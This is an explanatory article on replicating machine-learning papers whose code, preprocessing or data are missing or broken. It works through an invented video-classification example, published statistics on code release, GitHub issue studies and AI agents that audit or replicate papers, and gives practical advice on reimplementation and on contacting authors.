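# Replicating machine-learning papers when code, preprocessing or data files are missing or broken

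## The parts of a machine-learning experiment and how they go missing

In machine learning, a program called a model learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most research in the field is experimental. A team trains a model on some data, tests it on other data, and publishes a paper with the score. A replication is an independent attempt to obtain the same result, even if the replicator has to rebuild parts of the experiment.

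A paper alone is often not enough to replicate an experiment, because the experiment also depends on code, data, configuration files, logs and other materials, usually called artifacts. Some artifacts are never released. Others are released but are incomplete, do not match the paper, or were hosted on a server that has since gone offline.

Consider an invented paper on video classification, the task of assigning each short clip to a category such as "playing guitar". The researchers report 80.0% accuracy on 1,000 test clips, meaning their model put 800 clips in the right category. They have released their model code, but not the script that prepared the videos for the model or the prepared videos. A replicator who downloads the original clips finds that 50 of the 1,000 test clips will not open.

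### One experiment, from video files to a score

The experiment starts from raw data, which in the invented paper are video files of different lengths, picture sizes and frame rates. Authors normally name the dataset and cite the publication that introduced it, but the exact copy they used exists only on their disks. Copies differ because maintainers remove or correct items and authors may use only part of a dataset. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to replicate 22 highly cited papers and found that some datasets online did not match the versions in the papers. In one case, the original authors had used a subset without specifying which items it contained. In the invented paper, nobody outside the team can tell whether the 50 broken clips ever opened for the authors.

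Preprocessing covers every step between the raw data and what the model receives, such as filtering, cleaning, resizing and, for text, tokenising (cutting it into the units that the model handles). Published recipes for video can look precise, but their settings vary. For one group of models, *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) describes scaling each video so that its larger side measured 340 pixels, resampling it to 25 frames per second, and looping clips that were too short. *AirLetters* (2024), which presents a dataset of characters that people drew in the air, describes resampling to 30 frames per second and scaling the shortest edge to 300 pixels. For a ten-second clip of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the Kinetics recipe yields 250 frames of about 340 by 191 pixels, while the AirLetters recipe yields 300 frames of about 533 by 300, each with about two and a half times as many pixels.

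There is more than one reasonable way to "resize the clips", so a paper that says only that leaves a replicator to guess the method. A more detailed description may still omit the program that decoded the video or the formula that blended neighbouring pixels during resizing. The order of the steps can matter too. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, uses the example of MNIST, a classic collection of handwritten digits, whose makers located each digit's centre of mass and moved the digit to the middle of the image. He points out that we can't assume the result would be the same if those two steps were swapped.

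Preprocessing produces the processed dataset. A replicator who has this dataset can skip preprocessing, and one who has the preprocessing script can recreate it if the raw data are still usable. The invented paper came with neither. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), which compares bioinformatics papers with their code, describes projects whose public repositories held trained models and processed datasets but no code for training or preprocessing. Outsiders can test such a model but cannot check how its data were processed.

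Researchers then split the data into three parts. They use the training part to adjust the model, the validation part to choose settings, and the test part to get the score they report. Papers usually give the size of each part, but the list of which item went where is in a file or comes from a random draw in the code, and a different draw gives a different test set. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, cite a study of programs that analyse sentence structure, in which scores differed by 2% to 12% between models trained on the standard split and on random ones. A careless split also risks leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its score. With video, this can happen when one clip from a recording is in the training part and another is in the test part.

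During training, the program shows the model examples and corrects it in small steps. The paper normally gives the architecture, which is the arrangement of the model's layers, and the main hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, the size of each corrective step. Other details tend to be in the code: how the learning rate changes over time, which random distortions the program applies to the training examples, the software versions, and the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Software documentation can also mislead replicators. In a case that the same review recounts, the documentation of Keras, a widely used software library, gave one formula for a model's starting values while the library used a modified one. Researchers who followed the documentation in a different library could not reproduce the results.

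Chance also affects results. The review cites an experiment in which the test accuracies of 16 identical training runs ranged from 9% to 99%. That case is extreme, but it shows why replicators also look for a seed or a set of repeated runs.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers it has learned. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can test the model without training it again. But Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) note in *Position* that an outsider can hardly find out the training data and procedure from the weights alone.

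Evaluation turns the model's answers on the test part into a score. For accuracy the sum is simple:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{test items classified correctly}}{\text{test items counted}} = \frac{800}{1000} = 80.0\%$$

Authors name the metric in the paper, but the evaluation script determines the details, such as whether a clip that will not open still counts in the denominator. The script also determines whether the model gets help from common techniques such as test-time augmentation, in which the model classifies several altered versions of one item and the script combines the answers, and ensembling, which combines several models. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that authors sometimes use these techniques to reach a record score, barely mention them in the paper, and leave them out of the public code. They have also seen authors drop difficult test items.

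The reader ends up with a number in a table. An 80.0% may be the result of one run, the average of five, or the best of twenty. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) lists reporting only the best test run among the habits that hinder replication. For the invented paper, logs would show which of these the 80.0% was, and a file with the model's answer for each clip would show which 800 clips it got right.

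### Omissions and contradictions

A missing file is the easiest gap to notice. *ReproBridge* (2026), a project in which AI agents compared papers with their released code without running it, distinguishes between code that is missing for some step, details that are missing from the paper, and disagreements between the paper and the code. In one disagreement, the paper gave a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ but the released training scripts used $10^{-3}$. In another, the code squared a distance that the paper described as unsquared, which changes the corrections the model receives during training. Both programs could run to the end without an error.

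If the code is missing, the replicator must get it from the authors or write it. If the paper lacks a detail, the code may supply it. If the paper and code contradict each other, the replicator must find out which version produced the published number, and it may not be the one in the repository. The bioinformatics comparison includes a project whose paper described a weighted loss (the loss is the formula that measures the model's errors during training) that was nowhere in the repository. The researchers wrote to the authors and learned that the repository held an earlier version of the code, uploaded by mistake.

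Even careful authors would leave some details out. Gundersen argues that a fairly complex experiment involves too much detail to put in writing, because ordinary language is imprecise and journals and conferences limit page counts. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat top Go players. Researchers who tried to match its results found that the first paper lacked several details they needed.

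### Reruns and reimplementations

Running the original code on the original data is a rerun, while writing new code from the paper's description is a reimplementation. The literature has no settled terms for the two. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and found authors using "repeatability", "reproducibility" and "replicability" interchangeably. It reserves "reproducibility" for a different team using the original code and data, and "replicability" for a different team using different code, different data or both. Other authors swap or merge these terms, so it helps to check what the replicators actually ran.

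A rerun is quicker than a reimplementation, and a failed one has few possible causes: the files, the software, the hardware or chance. But a successful rerun also repeats any mistake in the original code. If the original script leaked test data into training, the rerun will reproduce the inflated score. A rerun does at least confirm that the released files can produce the published number, which is far from certain beforehand, so Gundersen slightly undersells it in writing that running the same program on the same hardware has little if any value because someone else merely pushes the button. A successful reimplementation is stronger evidence for the method, since two teams wrote separate programs and got the same answer. A failed one is hard to interpret, because the original may be wrong, the description may be incomplete, or the replicator may have made a mistake.

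Replications often combine released parts with parts the replicator has to rewrite. For the invented paper, a replicator can run the released model code unchanged but must write the preprocessing from whatever the paper contains. If the final score is 74%, the new preprocessing and the 50 clips are both obvious possible explanations.

### Four levels of release

Gundersen sorts replications by what the original authors shared and the replicators used. His four levels, with his labels, are these:

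| Level | What the authors released | What the replicator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | Paper only | Code and data |
| R2 Code | Paper and code | Data |
| R3 Data | Paper and data | Code |
| R4 Experiment | Paper, code and data | A computer and software that can run them |

Readers of older work should check whether R1 means the most or the least complete release. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) describes an earlier three-level scheme in which R1 meant the fullest release and R3 meant the method description alone.

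The level affects the odds of replicating a paper. In their replication study of highly cited papers, Gundersen, Cappelen and their colleagues reproduced at least part of the results for six of seven R4 papers, against five of fifteen R3 papers. The samples are small, and the team stopped after 40 hours on any one paper. Five of the ten R3 papers they counted as unsuccessful had produced no result at all, which is weaker evidence against a paper than a wrong number would be. Authors who share code may also be more careful in other ways. Still, the gap is wide, and one would expect it given how much work R3 leaves to the replicator.

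A level is a coarse label. In that study, a paper qualified as R4 if the method's code was public for at least one experiment, so the team sometimes had to write missing parts even for R4 papers. A paper with unreleased preprocessing kept its level if the team could rerun the steps or rebuild them simply. The team treated it as R3 if rebuilding involved several complex stages or the authors had edited data by hand. By that rule, the invented paper is R4 if its authors only resized the clips and sampled frames from them, and R3 if they also trimmed each clip by eye.

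### Why authors do not release everything

The most common reason researchers don't share code is that tidying it takes time, which 78% of the machine-learning researchers who answered a survey by Stodden (2010), in *The Scientific Method in Practice*, cited as a reason against sharing. Sometimes the developer has left. One author told Collberg and Proebsting (2016), in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, that only a former student had known how to operate the prototype. Companies keep code secret for legal or security reasons or to slow down competitors, and a usual compromise, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues, is to release the weights and the code that runs them but not the training code. Researchers also withhold data about people to protect their privacy. *Survey about Barriers and Solutions for Enhancing Computational Reproducibility in Scientific Research* (2025), which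 covered many disciplines, found that 41% of those who answered the question named sensitive data as an obstacle. Many other datasets belong to someone else, and their licences may not allow researchers to share a processed copy.

Both surveys are small, with a little over 130 respondents each, and people may prefer to cite lack of time over fear that others will find mistakes. Hicsonmez and colleagues do not accept untidy code or a departed developer as an excuse, because they think messy software makes the results doubtful. The reasons matter to a replicator mostly because they affect what an email to the researchers can obtain. An author who never had time to clean up a script can often send it as it is. A licence restriction is harder to get around, but it covers the data. If a licence forbids sharing the resized clips from the invented paper, the researchers can normally still publish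 the script that resized them.

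## Checking what the authors released

A replicator needs to check what is already public to know which file to ask the authors for, and a request for one named file is more likely to succeed. The check needs no special hardware, and it shows how much of the experiment the replicator will have to rebuild, which is useful to know before booking computing time.

### Finding the links

The first place to look for code is the paper itself, where authors can link to it in the abstract, footnotes, the end of the introduction, a statement before the references, or appendices. The next is the supplement, a separate file that many conferences publish with the paper. Some authors put their code only there, as Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) noted in *RECLAIM* when they collected papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, to test whether AI agents could replicate them.

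If neither contains a link, the latest version of the preprint may, since authors sometimes add one after acceptance. It is also worth checking the authors' own web pages and their accounts on GitHub, where most machine-learning researchers publish code. Many papers link to a project page, which shows sample results and links to the repository. These pages are so common that Hicsonmez and colleagues, who tried to download the code of every paper from five conferences, wrote a routine to search them.

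A web search for the method's name may turn up someone else's reimplementation. It can help a lot later, but it can't show what the authors ran.

Until 2025 many replicators would have begun with Papers with Code, a free website that matched papers to repositories and ranked results on common tests. Coursera reports that it shut down in July 2025, but its data remain public. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, has the files as they stood at the end of that month. Its *paperswithcode Archive* includes a table of about 300,000 links between papers and code. The table is still a quick way to look up an older paper, but it doesn't include anything authors released later.

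Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, relaunched Papers with Code at a new address in May 2026, as he describes in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026). When someone submits a paper there, AI fills in the GitHub link, so a replicator should confirm that the link leads to the authors' own repository. The old site also hosted some datasets. In the forum post *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud asked whether to upload lost datasets again, and the one reply offered no explanation. If a paper links to a Papers with Code page for its data, the data may therefore no longer be there.

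### Opening the repository

Hicsonmez and colleagues found 9,331 probable code links for papers from four 2024 conferences, and about a quarter of them failed to clone, meaning the repository could not be copied to the team's machine. Most of those addresses were unreachable, although the team's software had sometimes picked a link to a tool that a paper's authors used rather than to their own code. When a link is dead, the account may have been renamed, another user may have kept a copy, or a web archive may hold one.

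Of the 7,060 repositories that did clone, one in five contained neither training nor test code. Some held only a short README, the text file that introduces a project. The team also easily found repositories that still carried the notice "code coming soon" after a year or more. GitHub shows the date of the last change, and if that date is long past, a replicator can treat the code as missing and write to the authors.

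The released code may cover only part of the experiment. The quickest way to check is to look for the command that produces the number to be replicated, such as the 80.0% in the invented video paper. Often the repository has a command for testing a trained model but none for training it. In other cases it has both, but only for some of the datasets in the paper.

A missing preprocessing script is harder to notice because the rest of the code looks complete without it. The best place to look is the data loader, the code that reads files from disk and passes them to the model. The replicator notes which files it opens, then searches the repository for a script that creates them. In the invented paper, the data loader opens a folder of prepared clips, but nothing in the repository writes to that folder. The acknowledgements in the README may still lead to the script, since researchers often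 adapt an earlier team's code and the script may be in the repository they started from.

Data and weights need to be downloaded to check that they are available, since a working link can lead to a missing file. Salunkhe and colleagues counted an artifact as available only if their software could fetch it, and counted anything behind a paywall, sign-up form or permission request as unavailable. A person can fill in a form, but it makes sense to do so early in case approval is slow. The settings published with the weights also need checking against the paper. For seven of the 100 papers in Salunkhe and colleagues' final set, the released configuration file or model card (a description published with the weights) gave a different setting from the paper.

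In *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) checked 1,008 live repositories linked from papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of these, 95% had a README, but only 39.2% had one of the two standard files that list the software the code depends on. Roughly a quarter had a packaging file, which may record this for some of the others. Without any such list, the replicator must guess the versions, usually from the date of the paper.

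About half of the repositories had a licence. Without one, GitHub's terms let the public view a repository and copy it within the site but do not allow other uses, which matters to a replicator who wants to publish a corrected version.

Repositories also change. Wolter and Veeramacheneni looked at the repositories in their study in 2025 and warn that they don't know what these contained at the time of the conference. A replicator should write down the date and the identifier of the exact version, which GitHub assigns to every change.

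### Four counts of released code

Researchers have found that from about 20% to over 75% of papers come with code. The figures differ mostly because they looked in different places and accepted different things as code.

The lowest number comes from Seo and colleagues, who built Paper2Code, a system that writes code from papers. They found a GitHub link in the online abstracts of 19.5% of papers accepted to NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. Few authors put the link in the abstract, so this count misses most released code.

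For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the full text of 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. They counted a paper's code as open if the text mentioned a link, and the model did not open the links or read supplements. An earlier study by Gundersen, a member of the team, and Kjensmo had checked whether links worked, but the team dropped that condition because the language models couldn't check it.

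They also compared the model's answers with their own reading of 160 papers. The model found 97% of the papers with open code, but 11% of the papers it identified did not have open code. If the error rates were the same in 2024, the true share that year would be about 63% rather than 69%.

Hicsonmez and colleagues went a step further and downloaded the repositories. For the same three conferences that Seo and colleagues covered, their counts can be added up to show how the number shrinks at each step:

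| Step, for 8,967 papers accepted in 2024 | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The software found a probable code link | 7,482 | 83% |
| The repository cloned | 5,564 | 62% |
| It contained training or test code | 4,405 | 49% |
| It contained training code | 4,077 | 45% |
| It offered trained weights | 1,755 | 20% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues also used a language model to judge what each repository contained. They tuned its instructions on 100 papers and say that it slightly overestimates how many have code or weights. By this method, then, at most about half of the papers have usable code. Coakley and colleagues' 69% is between the figures for the first two steps, as one would expect from a count of links.

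*RECLAIM* reports the highest share of papers with usable code. Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to check a sample of NeurIPS 2025 papers, including their supplements, and published shares for 687 of them. Code, data and weights were all available for 33%, and another 44% lacked only the weights. Of the rest, 13% had no code, 5% depended on something inaccessible, and 5% were not empirical. So at least 77% had usable code, compared with 49% in Hicsonmez and colleagues' count for the same conference.

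Reading the supplements explains some of this difference, but the sample probably explains more. It included only papers with a preprint, and authors who post preprints may share code more often. The team also started with 1,000 papers and excluded 313 that their software could not fully verify. If none of those had usable code, the share would fall from 77% to about 53%, close to the lower count. People later checked 200 papers by hand, but the percentages come from the software alone.

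| Count | Papers | What had to be there | Share with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS 2024 | GitHub link in the abstract | 19.5% |
| Coakley and colleagues | Empirical papers, five conferences, 2024 | Link anywhere in the paper's text | 69% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS 2024 | Repository with training or test code | 49% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025 | Code that software could fetch, from paper or supplement | 77% |

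Of the four figures, the 49% is the most useful for someone starting a replication, because it is closest to what a person finds after following the link. But it counts a repository with only test code as a success, and none of the four covers preprocessing.

### Whether release fell in 2025

Hicsonmez and colleagues also report that the share of papers with code dropped markedly in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, which include the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ICCV. Their appendix gives the raw counts, so readers can recalculate the shares. The table compares 2025 with each conference's previous edition, which for ICCV was in 2023.

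| Conference | Training or test code, previous | 2025 | Training code, previous | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46.2% | 44.1% | 43.2% | 38.7% |
| ICCV | 47.9% | 41.0% | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| ICLR | 52.2% | 51.3% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| ICML | 43.7% | 44.5% | 40.2% | 39.4% |
| NeurIPS | 50.9% | 49.3% | 47.1% | 36.4% |

The share of papers with any code rose slightly at ICML, fell by less than one percentage point at ICLR, and fell sharply only at ICCV. Training code became rarer at every conference, though, so the share with any code understates the loss to replicators, who can check only the finished model when the training code is missing.

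The NeurIPS 2025 row looks wrong. It lists 1,927 papers with training code, 2,079 with test code and 2,608 with at least one of the two. These counts are possible together, but the combined count is 25% above the larger of its two parts, while in every other row of the appendix the difference is less than 9%. If NeurIPS 2025 followed that pattern, the combined count would be at most about 2,260, or 43% of papers, and the share would have fallen eight percentage points since 2024 instead of less than two.

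The software found a probable code link in 96% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers, but 41% of those links failed to clone, compared with 25% the year before. Many probably never pointed to the authors' code.

Timing may account for part of the decline. ICCV and NeurIPS, which had the steepest falls in training code, took place in October and December 2025. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected their citation counts in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories at around the same time, researchers who presented at those conferences had only weeks to upload their code, compared with years for older papers. The decline is therefore weak evidence that researchers in general are sharing less code.

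### What the 64% estimate means

Coakley and colleagues went on from counting links to estimating how many papers an independent team could replicate. They sorted the empirical papers of 2024 into three groups. In 64%, the authors linked to code and used open data; in 27%, the data were open but there was no code; the other 9% relied on private data. Then they borrowed the success rates from the small replication study described in the previous section, 86% with code and data and 33% with data alone:

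$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64$$

The result equals the share of papers with code and open data only by coincidence. The estimate in effect treats papers with private data as impossible to replicate, because they add nothing to the sum. The same arithmetic gives 28% for 2014, when only 11% of papers had both code and open data.

The 64% figure is inferred from what authors released, and nobody has tested it by replicating the 2024 papers. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge this and call the estimate highly uncertain. The two success rates come from so few papers that putting the ends of their 95% confidence intervals into the formula gives estimates from about 35% to 78%.

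Another problem is that the 86% came from papers whose code the replicators could obtain, while the 64% counts papers that mention a link, and many links fail. If only half of all papers had usable code and open data, and 41% had open data alone, the formula would give about 57%. The invented video paper would be among the successes in either version, since its authors published model code and used public clips, even though the preprocessing is gone and 50 test clips won't open. The trend since 2014 is more believable than the level, because the same assumptions apply to every year.

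### Problems that other users have reported

The people who have already tried to run the code are another source of information. GitHub lets users post an "issue", a public message about a problem, on a repository's page. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected 7,553 issues about replication from the repositories of 1,149 papers at NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. They sorted the problems into four types:

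- *Crash immediate*: the program fails at the start, for example because a piece of software is missing.
- *Crash late*: the program starts and then fails during training or evaluation, for example because it runs out of memory.
- *Silent wrong setup*: what the authors released does not match the experiment in the paper, even if each script runs without an error. The settings may differ, or the released weights may be the wrong ones.
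- *Silent wrong number*: the program runs to the end and gives a result that disagrees with the paper.

Silent wrong setup was the largest type in every group of papers, at 52% to 59% of issues. This type also includes files that the authors left out, which are easy to notice. Even so, a program that runs without errors is poor evidence that a replicator has the right experiment. The percentages can't show how common these problems are across all repositories, because Li and colleagues kept only papers with at least one such issue and left out repositories with more than 100, and a repository with no issues may have had no users.

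A replicator can read the issues, including the closed ones, where the authors' answers often contain details missing from the paper. Li and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could predict the issues without running anything. They gave the agent the paper and a copy of the repository, without internet access or a record of past changes. For issues the authors had since closed, the copy dated from just before a user reported the issue, so the agent could not see the fix.

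The agent read the files and compared the documented commands, settings and downloads with one another and with the paper. It then listed likely problems, most likely first, with the evidence for each. Another language model compared the first ten problems with those users had reported. One user had asked about a command for testing on real data, which did not work and looked like a copy of the command for simulated data. An agent found the same problem by reading the files.

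The best of the four agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, found at least one exact match, meaning the same problem with the same trigger, for 59.7% of the ICLR 2026 papers. It found at least one related problem for 89.7%, but a related match could be a different fault in the right part of the release, such as the evaluation script.

Both numbers are generous because a paper counted if at least one of ten guesses was a hit. Of all the individual issues, the agent found something related to 58.1% and exactly matched 25.4%. The language model that judged the matches was also somewhat lenient. A person reviewed 100 pairs it had accepted as exact or related and rejected 16 of them.

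Li and colleagues checked for false alarms by running the agents on repaired code for 150 issues that the authors had fixed. At most 3.5% of papers still drew a warning about the old problem. This shows that the agents responded to the repairs, but not that their other warnings were right. The team found better evidence for those in 89 cases where the agent's top warning matched no reported issue. Files in every case contained concrete evidence for the warning. A correct warning can match no issue because users report only some of what is wrong, often just the first obstacle they meet.

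An audit like this costs about $1.26 per paper, so it is a cheap way to decide where to look first. Giving the agent the paper as well as the code raised exact matches from 50.7% to 59.7% of papers, which suggests that a human replicator should also read the two side by side. The agents were best at finding immediate crashes and setups that were wrong but raised no error. They were worse at finding late crashes and wrong numbers, which often show up only when the code runs. For the invented paper, an agent would probably notice that no script creates the prepared clips, but it could not detect the 50 broken videos, because they are not in the repository.

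## Writing missing code from the paper

When the code is missing and the authors cannot supply it, the replicator has to write it. AI tools can now do much of the programming, but a paper's description usually fits several programs, most of which will run to the end and produce a believable score.

To follow the whole procedure, suppose the invented video paper had been released without code. The replicator has the paper, which reports 80.0% accuracy, and the public clips.

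### A target and a tolerance

Most papers report more results than a replicator has time to reproduce. The 22 papers studied by Gundersen and colleagues contained 345 experiments, counting each method on each dataset as one. The replicator should start by choosing a single number to aim for. When Salunkhe and colleagues set targets for AI agents, they picked the least resource-intensive configuration in each paper that still supported its central claim. Before any agent started, they recorded the configuration, the metric, the published value, the data behind it and the score that would count as success. One target, from SharpZO, a method for adapting a model that links images with text, was 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, with 16 training examples per category.

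How closely a reimplementation must match the published result depends on the claim. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reimplement 255 papers and used several rules to judge whether he had succeeded. If a paper reported a speed-up of 700 times, he accepted 300, because such figures depend heavily on programming details. If a paper ranked its method against others, his version had to match at least 90% of the rankings. As a last resort, he accepted any number at most 10% worse than the published one.

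By that last rule, any score of 72% or higher would replicate the invented paper's 80.0%, which is too generous for many claims. If the paper claimed to beat an earlier model by three points, a replicator who gets 74% passes without reproducing that improvement. *ReproBridge* also treats a score far above the published one as a mismatch, which is sensible because an unexpectedly high score can be a sign of leakage.

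The replicator should write down the target and tolerance before the first run, since it is tempting to keep adjusting a program until the published number appears. *ReproBridge* required the people producing its reference scores to choose the number of runs and the seeds before they saw any result, and barred them from repeating a valid run because its score was disappointing.

### What the paper leaves open

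The next step is to read the paper and its appendices and identify which necessary implementation decisions they leave out. Gundersen and colleagues found ambiguous descriptions of the implementation in 12 of the 22 papers they examined. Raff did not record why his attempts failed, but from memory he lists unclear notation, steps missing from the algorithm, formulas whose derivatives he had to work out himself, and small settings that mattered a great deal. Derivatives are less of a problem today because common libraries compute them automatically.

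Here is part of such a list for the invented paper:

| Decision | What the invented authors wrote | Plausible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | "We start from a pretrained model" | Pretrained on photographs, or on other videos |
| Learning rate | "decayed during training" | Cut in steps, or lowered smoothly |
| Length of training | "until convergence" | A fixed number of passes, or a stop when validation accuracy levels off |
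| Testing | Nothing | One view of each clip, or several views averaged |

These four gaps alone allow 16 different programs. Further reading can close some of them. If the paper has a preprint, the document's source files may be available as well as the PDF. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), an AI agent searches these files, including leftover ones that the main document does not use, because they sometimes contain details of the method.

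For the gaps that remain, Hans and Bilionis recommend treating each interpretation as a hypothesis to test and record. *ReproBridge* has a useful format for the record, which lists where in the paper the gap occurs, what the replicator chose and why, how sensitive the result is to the choice, and which results it affects. Anyone who later learns what the authors did can change one entry and rerun the program.

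A replicator should not fill a gap in a paper by trying every reading and keeping the one that gives the published score. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), a test of AI agents on thirteen astronomy papers, found that eleven of the papers left at least one choice in the analysis open. For one paper, twelve runnable versions gave distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one of them matched the published value of about 2.70. Such a match is weak evidence that the replicator has found the original method, because one of twelve attempts spread over that range is likely to land close. In machine learning, this practice has the further problem of choosing settings by their test score. The replicator should compare readings on the validation set and use the test set once, at the end.

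### Writing to the authors

The list also makes a good email. Raff wrote to the authors of 50 of his 255 papers and heard back from 26. His totals imply the last row of this table, which he does not give:

| | Papers | Reimplemented | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors replied | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Authors did not reply | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Raff did not reach out, or found no address | 205 | 139 | 68% |

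The gap between 85% and 4% doesn't measure the effect of a reply. Raff often wrote because he was stuck, so the 50 papers he wrote about were probably harder than the rest. That would explain why he replicated only 46% of them, compared with 68% of the others. Authors who answer emails may also write clearer papers and keep better records. Raff adds that a reply may simply have motivated him to continue.

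Gundersen and colleagues misread Raff's figures when they write that contacting authors raised his success rate from 63.5% to 84%. The 63.5% is his rate for all 255 papers, and the 84% is his rate for the 26 of those papers whose authors replied. His data don't include success rates before and after contacting authors.

Emailing a paper's authors takes little effort, and it makes sense to do it before writing code, since a reply can take weeks. Questions with short answers work best. "Did you lower the learning rate in steps or smoothly?" is easier to answer than "Could you describe your training procedure?", and the author may remember the answer.

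### Building and checking one part at a time

If a replicator writes the whole program, trains for a week and gets 61%, the fault could be anywhere. It is much cheaper to test each part against a number that the authors published, or one that follows from arithmetic, before starting a long run. For the invented paper, the order could be:

1. **Scoring.** Give the scoring code a made-up list with 800 correct answers out of 1,000 and check that it returns 80.0%. Then download an earlier model that the authors compared with their own, run it on the test clips, and see whether it gets the score in their table. If it does, the test data and the scoring are probably right.
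2. **Model.** Count the model's weights and compare the total with the one in the paper. A missing layer or a layer of the wrong size usually changes the count.
3. **Loss.** Before training, a classifier that spreads its guesses evenly over 100 categories should have a standard classification loss of about ln 100, or 4.6. A very different value points to a mistake in the labels or the formula.
4. **Training.** Train on a few dozen clips. A working program should soon learn them by heart, and one that can't has a bug.
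5. **A small published result.** Run the cheapest experiment in the paper, perhaps a smaller version of the model, before the one that produced the 80.0%.

Salunkhe and colleagues read through the records of 400 attempts by AI agents and found that successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the new part against a quantity in the paper before they used computing time on it. Trying the program at a small scale made less difference, as 45 of the 73 successful runs did so (62%), but so did 148 of the 299 failed ones (49%). A small trial shows that a program runs, but a comparison with a number from the paper is needed to show that it is the right program.

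Raff had more success replicating papers that contained more tables, while the number of graphs had no clear effect. This may be because tables give the replicator exact values to aim for, which graphs usually don't.

Once the parts pass, the replicator can start the full run. Gundersen's team set every seed explicitly and saved each method's full output as well as the final scores, which is worth copying because it allows a clip-by-clip comparison later. It also helps to decide in advance when to stop. Gundersen's team had its 40-hour limit, whereas Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off.

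### Twenty-two papers, with and without code

Gundersen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how much missing code hinders replication. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, by citation counts in January 2018. Eight of the 30 papers needed data or hardware the team could not obtain. For the other 22, the team searched the paper, the web and the authors' pages for code. They did not write to anyone, because they believed the documentation should contain all the necessary information.

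They called an experiment a match if it gave the same numbers as the original, or different numbers that led to the same conclusion:

| Released | Papers | Every completed experiment matched | Some matched | None matched | No experiment completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Full and partial matches together give the 86% and 33% that Coakley and colleagues borrowed for their estimate. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson method because it suits small samples, are about 49% to 97% for papers with code and 15% to 58% for papers without, so they overlap slightly. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The study therefore supports the common-sense view that code helps, but it can't establish how much.

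A paper could also count as replicated when the team had reproduced few of its experiments. It was a full success if every experiment they completed matched, so a paper on image quality qualified even though they completed only one of its ten experiments. One paper without code counts as a partial success, although only one of its 68 experiments matched and about seven failed. The team finished every experiment for only three papers, none of which came with code. Only one of those three matched throughout, and it contained a single experiment.

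The 33% depends heavily on the time limit. The team completed nothing for five papers. It ran out of time on three, and the other two were described too vaguely to implement in the hours available. The team also acknowledges knowing less about some topics than a specialist would. A group with more time or expertise might have replicated several more papers.

The version in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, is the one to use for checking these figures, because the preprint by Gundersen and colleagues lists a different outcome for five of the 22 papers. Only one paper is a full success in the preprint's list, although the count in its abstract is six.

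### Which problems went with failure

The team also recorded what went wrong, and sorted it into 20 types of problem. Four types concern the data:

| Problem | Papers affected | Of these, not replicated | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset online did not match the one in the paper | 5 | 5 | −1.00 |
| The authors used a subset without specifying which | 1 | 1 | −0.20 |
| The authors did not share the preprocessed or augmented data | 4 | 3 | −0.06 |
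| The authors did not describe the split | 4 | 4 | −0.82 |

The last column comes from a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the probability of success from the problems a paper has:

$$P(\text{replicated}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.20 + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_{20} x_{20})}}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the paper has problem $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is that problem's weight. A negative weight lowers the probability. The formula gives a paper with no problems a 55% chance of success. The chance falls to 31% if the only problem is a mismatched dataset, and to 53% if the only problem is unshared preprocessed data.

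The regression doesn't show that unshared preprocessing is harmless. The team fitted 20 weights and a constant to only 22 papers and had no separate papers to test the result on. With nearly as many adjustable numbers as papers, it isn't surprising that the formula sorts 20 of the 22 correctly. When a paper has several problems, the regression also has to divide the effect among them, and with only four papers that had unshared preprocessing, the division is close to arbitrary. Three of those four papers failed, compared with half of the papers overall.

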